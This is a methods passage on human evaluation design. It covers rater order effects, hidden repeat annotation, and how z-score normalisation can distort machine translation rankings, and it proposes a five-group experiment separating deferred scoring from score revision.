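Some analyses require knowing the order in which each rater scored the items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a model that estimates carry-over from the previous item separately for each rater, which can reveal carry-over that cancels out in an average over raters. The model also lets the link between quality and scores become stronger or weaker over the session, as raters learn or tire. The paper applies the model to ratings of smells, for which the order was recorded, and not to AI outputs.

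Asking raters to judge some outputs again, with their earlier answers hidden, measures something different from letting them revise. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI-generated texts, mostly dialogues, in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The 25 annotators labelled persuasion techniques, such as flattery, and answered questions about intentions and consequences, but did not score the quality of the texts. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, then lost access to their earlier answers and labelled the first 30 again. Szczęsny and colleagues dropped one incomplete pair of first and repeated answers and released the other 749.

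A companion study, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), analysed the changes. The total number of technique labels fell only slightly, from 1,821 to 1,816, but this hid many individual changes, as on average only 65% of the labels for a technique stayed the same. Annotators' agreement with themselves was 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha.

It is harder to tell whether the second answers were better. Markiewicz and colleagues found that a language model did slightly better at spotting techniques when its 30 examples came from the second round instead of the first (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the test labels). But the test labels came from the same annotators, who labelled the other texts after a question-and-answer session about the task. That session took place between the two rounds, so the second round may match the test labels better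 because both followed the session, not because it was more accurate.

The annotators had also seen the 30 texts before. Holding back half of those texts until the final round would have separated general learning from the benefit of seeing the same text twice.

The annotators did two weeks of other work between the two rounds, so few can have remembered their exact answers. Hiding the earlier scores is less effective in an hour-long session, because a rater may well remember giving A a 70. Still, comparing hidden repeats with ordinary revisions would be a good test of anchoring. If raters change their scores by 10 points on average when they can't see the old ones, and by 4 when they can, the visible scores are probably anchoring them.

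### When normalising scores does harm

Researchers often adjust for harsh and lenient raters by converting scores to z-scores. They subtract the rater's mean from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation, so that each rater's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This works well if all the raters score the same outputs. If they score different ones, a low mean could come from a harsh rater or from poor outputs, and the formula treats both in the same way. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives a simple example with three sets of four translations:

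| Raw scores in the set | z-score of a translation with a raw score of 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

If the raters were equally strict and the sets differed in quality, normalising has made equal translations look unequal.

Knowles then tested this on real ratings of machine translations from 2018 to 2020, by removing the human translations from the data and recalculating the z-scores. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should not have changed. It changed in 4 of 21 rankings based on separate sentences and in 18 of 25 based on sentences in the context of a document.

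The difference comes from how the organisers filled each batch of about 100 sentences. A batch of separate sentences could include nearly every system. A batch of whole documents often had room for only some of them, so some systems were rated alongside stronger competitors than others were. Many of the changes were swaps between systems with very similar scores, so the harm is greatest when a study has to distinguish between systems of similar quality.

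*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), also on machine translation, reports that converting ratings to z-scores made repeated studies more likely to produce the same ranking. The conversion helped most when some raters did far more work than others, or when no single rater scored all the systems' translations of the same text.

The two results are compatible. Raters differ widely in how they use a scale, so removing those differences makes rankings more repeatable. But a repeatable ranking can still be wrong if one system is always rated alongside strong ones. The best solution is to give every rater a similar mix of systems and inputs, and then normalise. If that isn't possible, Knowles suggests that all raters also score one common set, which would supply the mean and standard deviation for adjusting their other scores. Encouragingly, Knowles and Lo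 later found that annotators mostly keep the same scoring habits on such a set.

For studies of order effects, z-scores have three further problems. Like other fixed corrections, they can't correct for a rater's scale shifting during the session. If locked scores make raters avoid the ends of the scale, z-scores stretch the narrowed range back out and hide the effect. An isolated rating has no z-score, because one score has no standard deviation. Comparisons between rating procedures should therefore use raw scores.

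### An experiment that separates timing from revision

Existing studies seldom change one rule at a time, so it is hard to say whether an improvement came from waiting to score, from permission to revise or from something else. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning raters to five groups. Four groups would cover the combinations of immediate or deferred scoring with locked or revisable scores. In the fifth, each person would rate only one output.

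On a deferred form with locked scores, each score becomes final as soon as the rater enters it. With revisable scores, the rater can change any of them until submitting the whole form. The other conditions should be as similar as possible:

- Raters in the four series groups see the same four answers, one at a time, in the balanced orders above. One answer is excellent and one is poor.
- They learn at the start when they will score and whether they can change their scores.
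- They can all reopen earlier answers to read them. Otherwise, only raters with revisable scores might get a second look, and the experiment would mix up rereading with revising.
- The deferred form lists the answers in a new random order, which separates the effect of reading an answer late from the effect of scoring it late.
- Nobody sees practice answers, because the fifth group's ratings would then no longer be isolated.

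| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does expecting more outputs make the first score milder? | Scores for the first answer with an immediate form and locked scores, against isolated ratings of the same answer |
| Does permission to revise make first scores bolder? | First scores with an immediate form, revisable against locked |
| Do revisions reduce position effects? | Effect of position on final scores with an immediate form, revisable against locked |
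| Does waiting to score reduce position effects? | Effect of position with locked scores, deferred against immediate |
| Can revision replace waiting? | Final scores with revisable scores, immediate against deferred |
| Does revision matter less after waiting? | Difference between revisable and locked scores with an immediate form, against the same difference with a deferred form |
| Does seeing other outputs change the ranking? | Ranking in each of the four series groups, against the ranking from isolated ratings |

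Comparing first and final scores within the immediate, revisable group shows how far raters moved their scores, and it needs no other group. But permission to revise may already have changed the first scores, so the comparison can't show how raters would have scored if their ratings had been locked.

If scores vary as much as in the earlier example, a study would need about 282 raters in each series group to detect a 5-point difference between two groups in how much scores rise from first to last position. That is 1,128 raters for the four groups, and isolated ratings of four answers would take another 1,128. Detecting opposite shifts for the excellent and the poor answer would take more raters, because each answer comes first for only a quarter of the raters in a group.

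A smaller study could keep just the two groups with immediate forms, one with locked scores and one with revisable scores. It would need about 564 people and would test whether revision reduces position effects and whether permission to revise makes raters bolder in their first scores.
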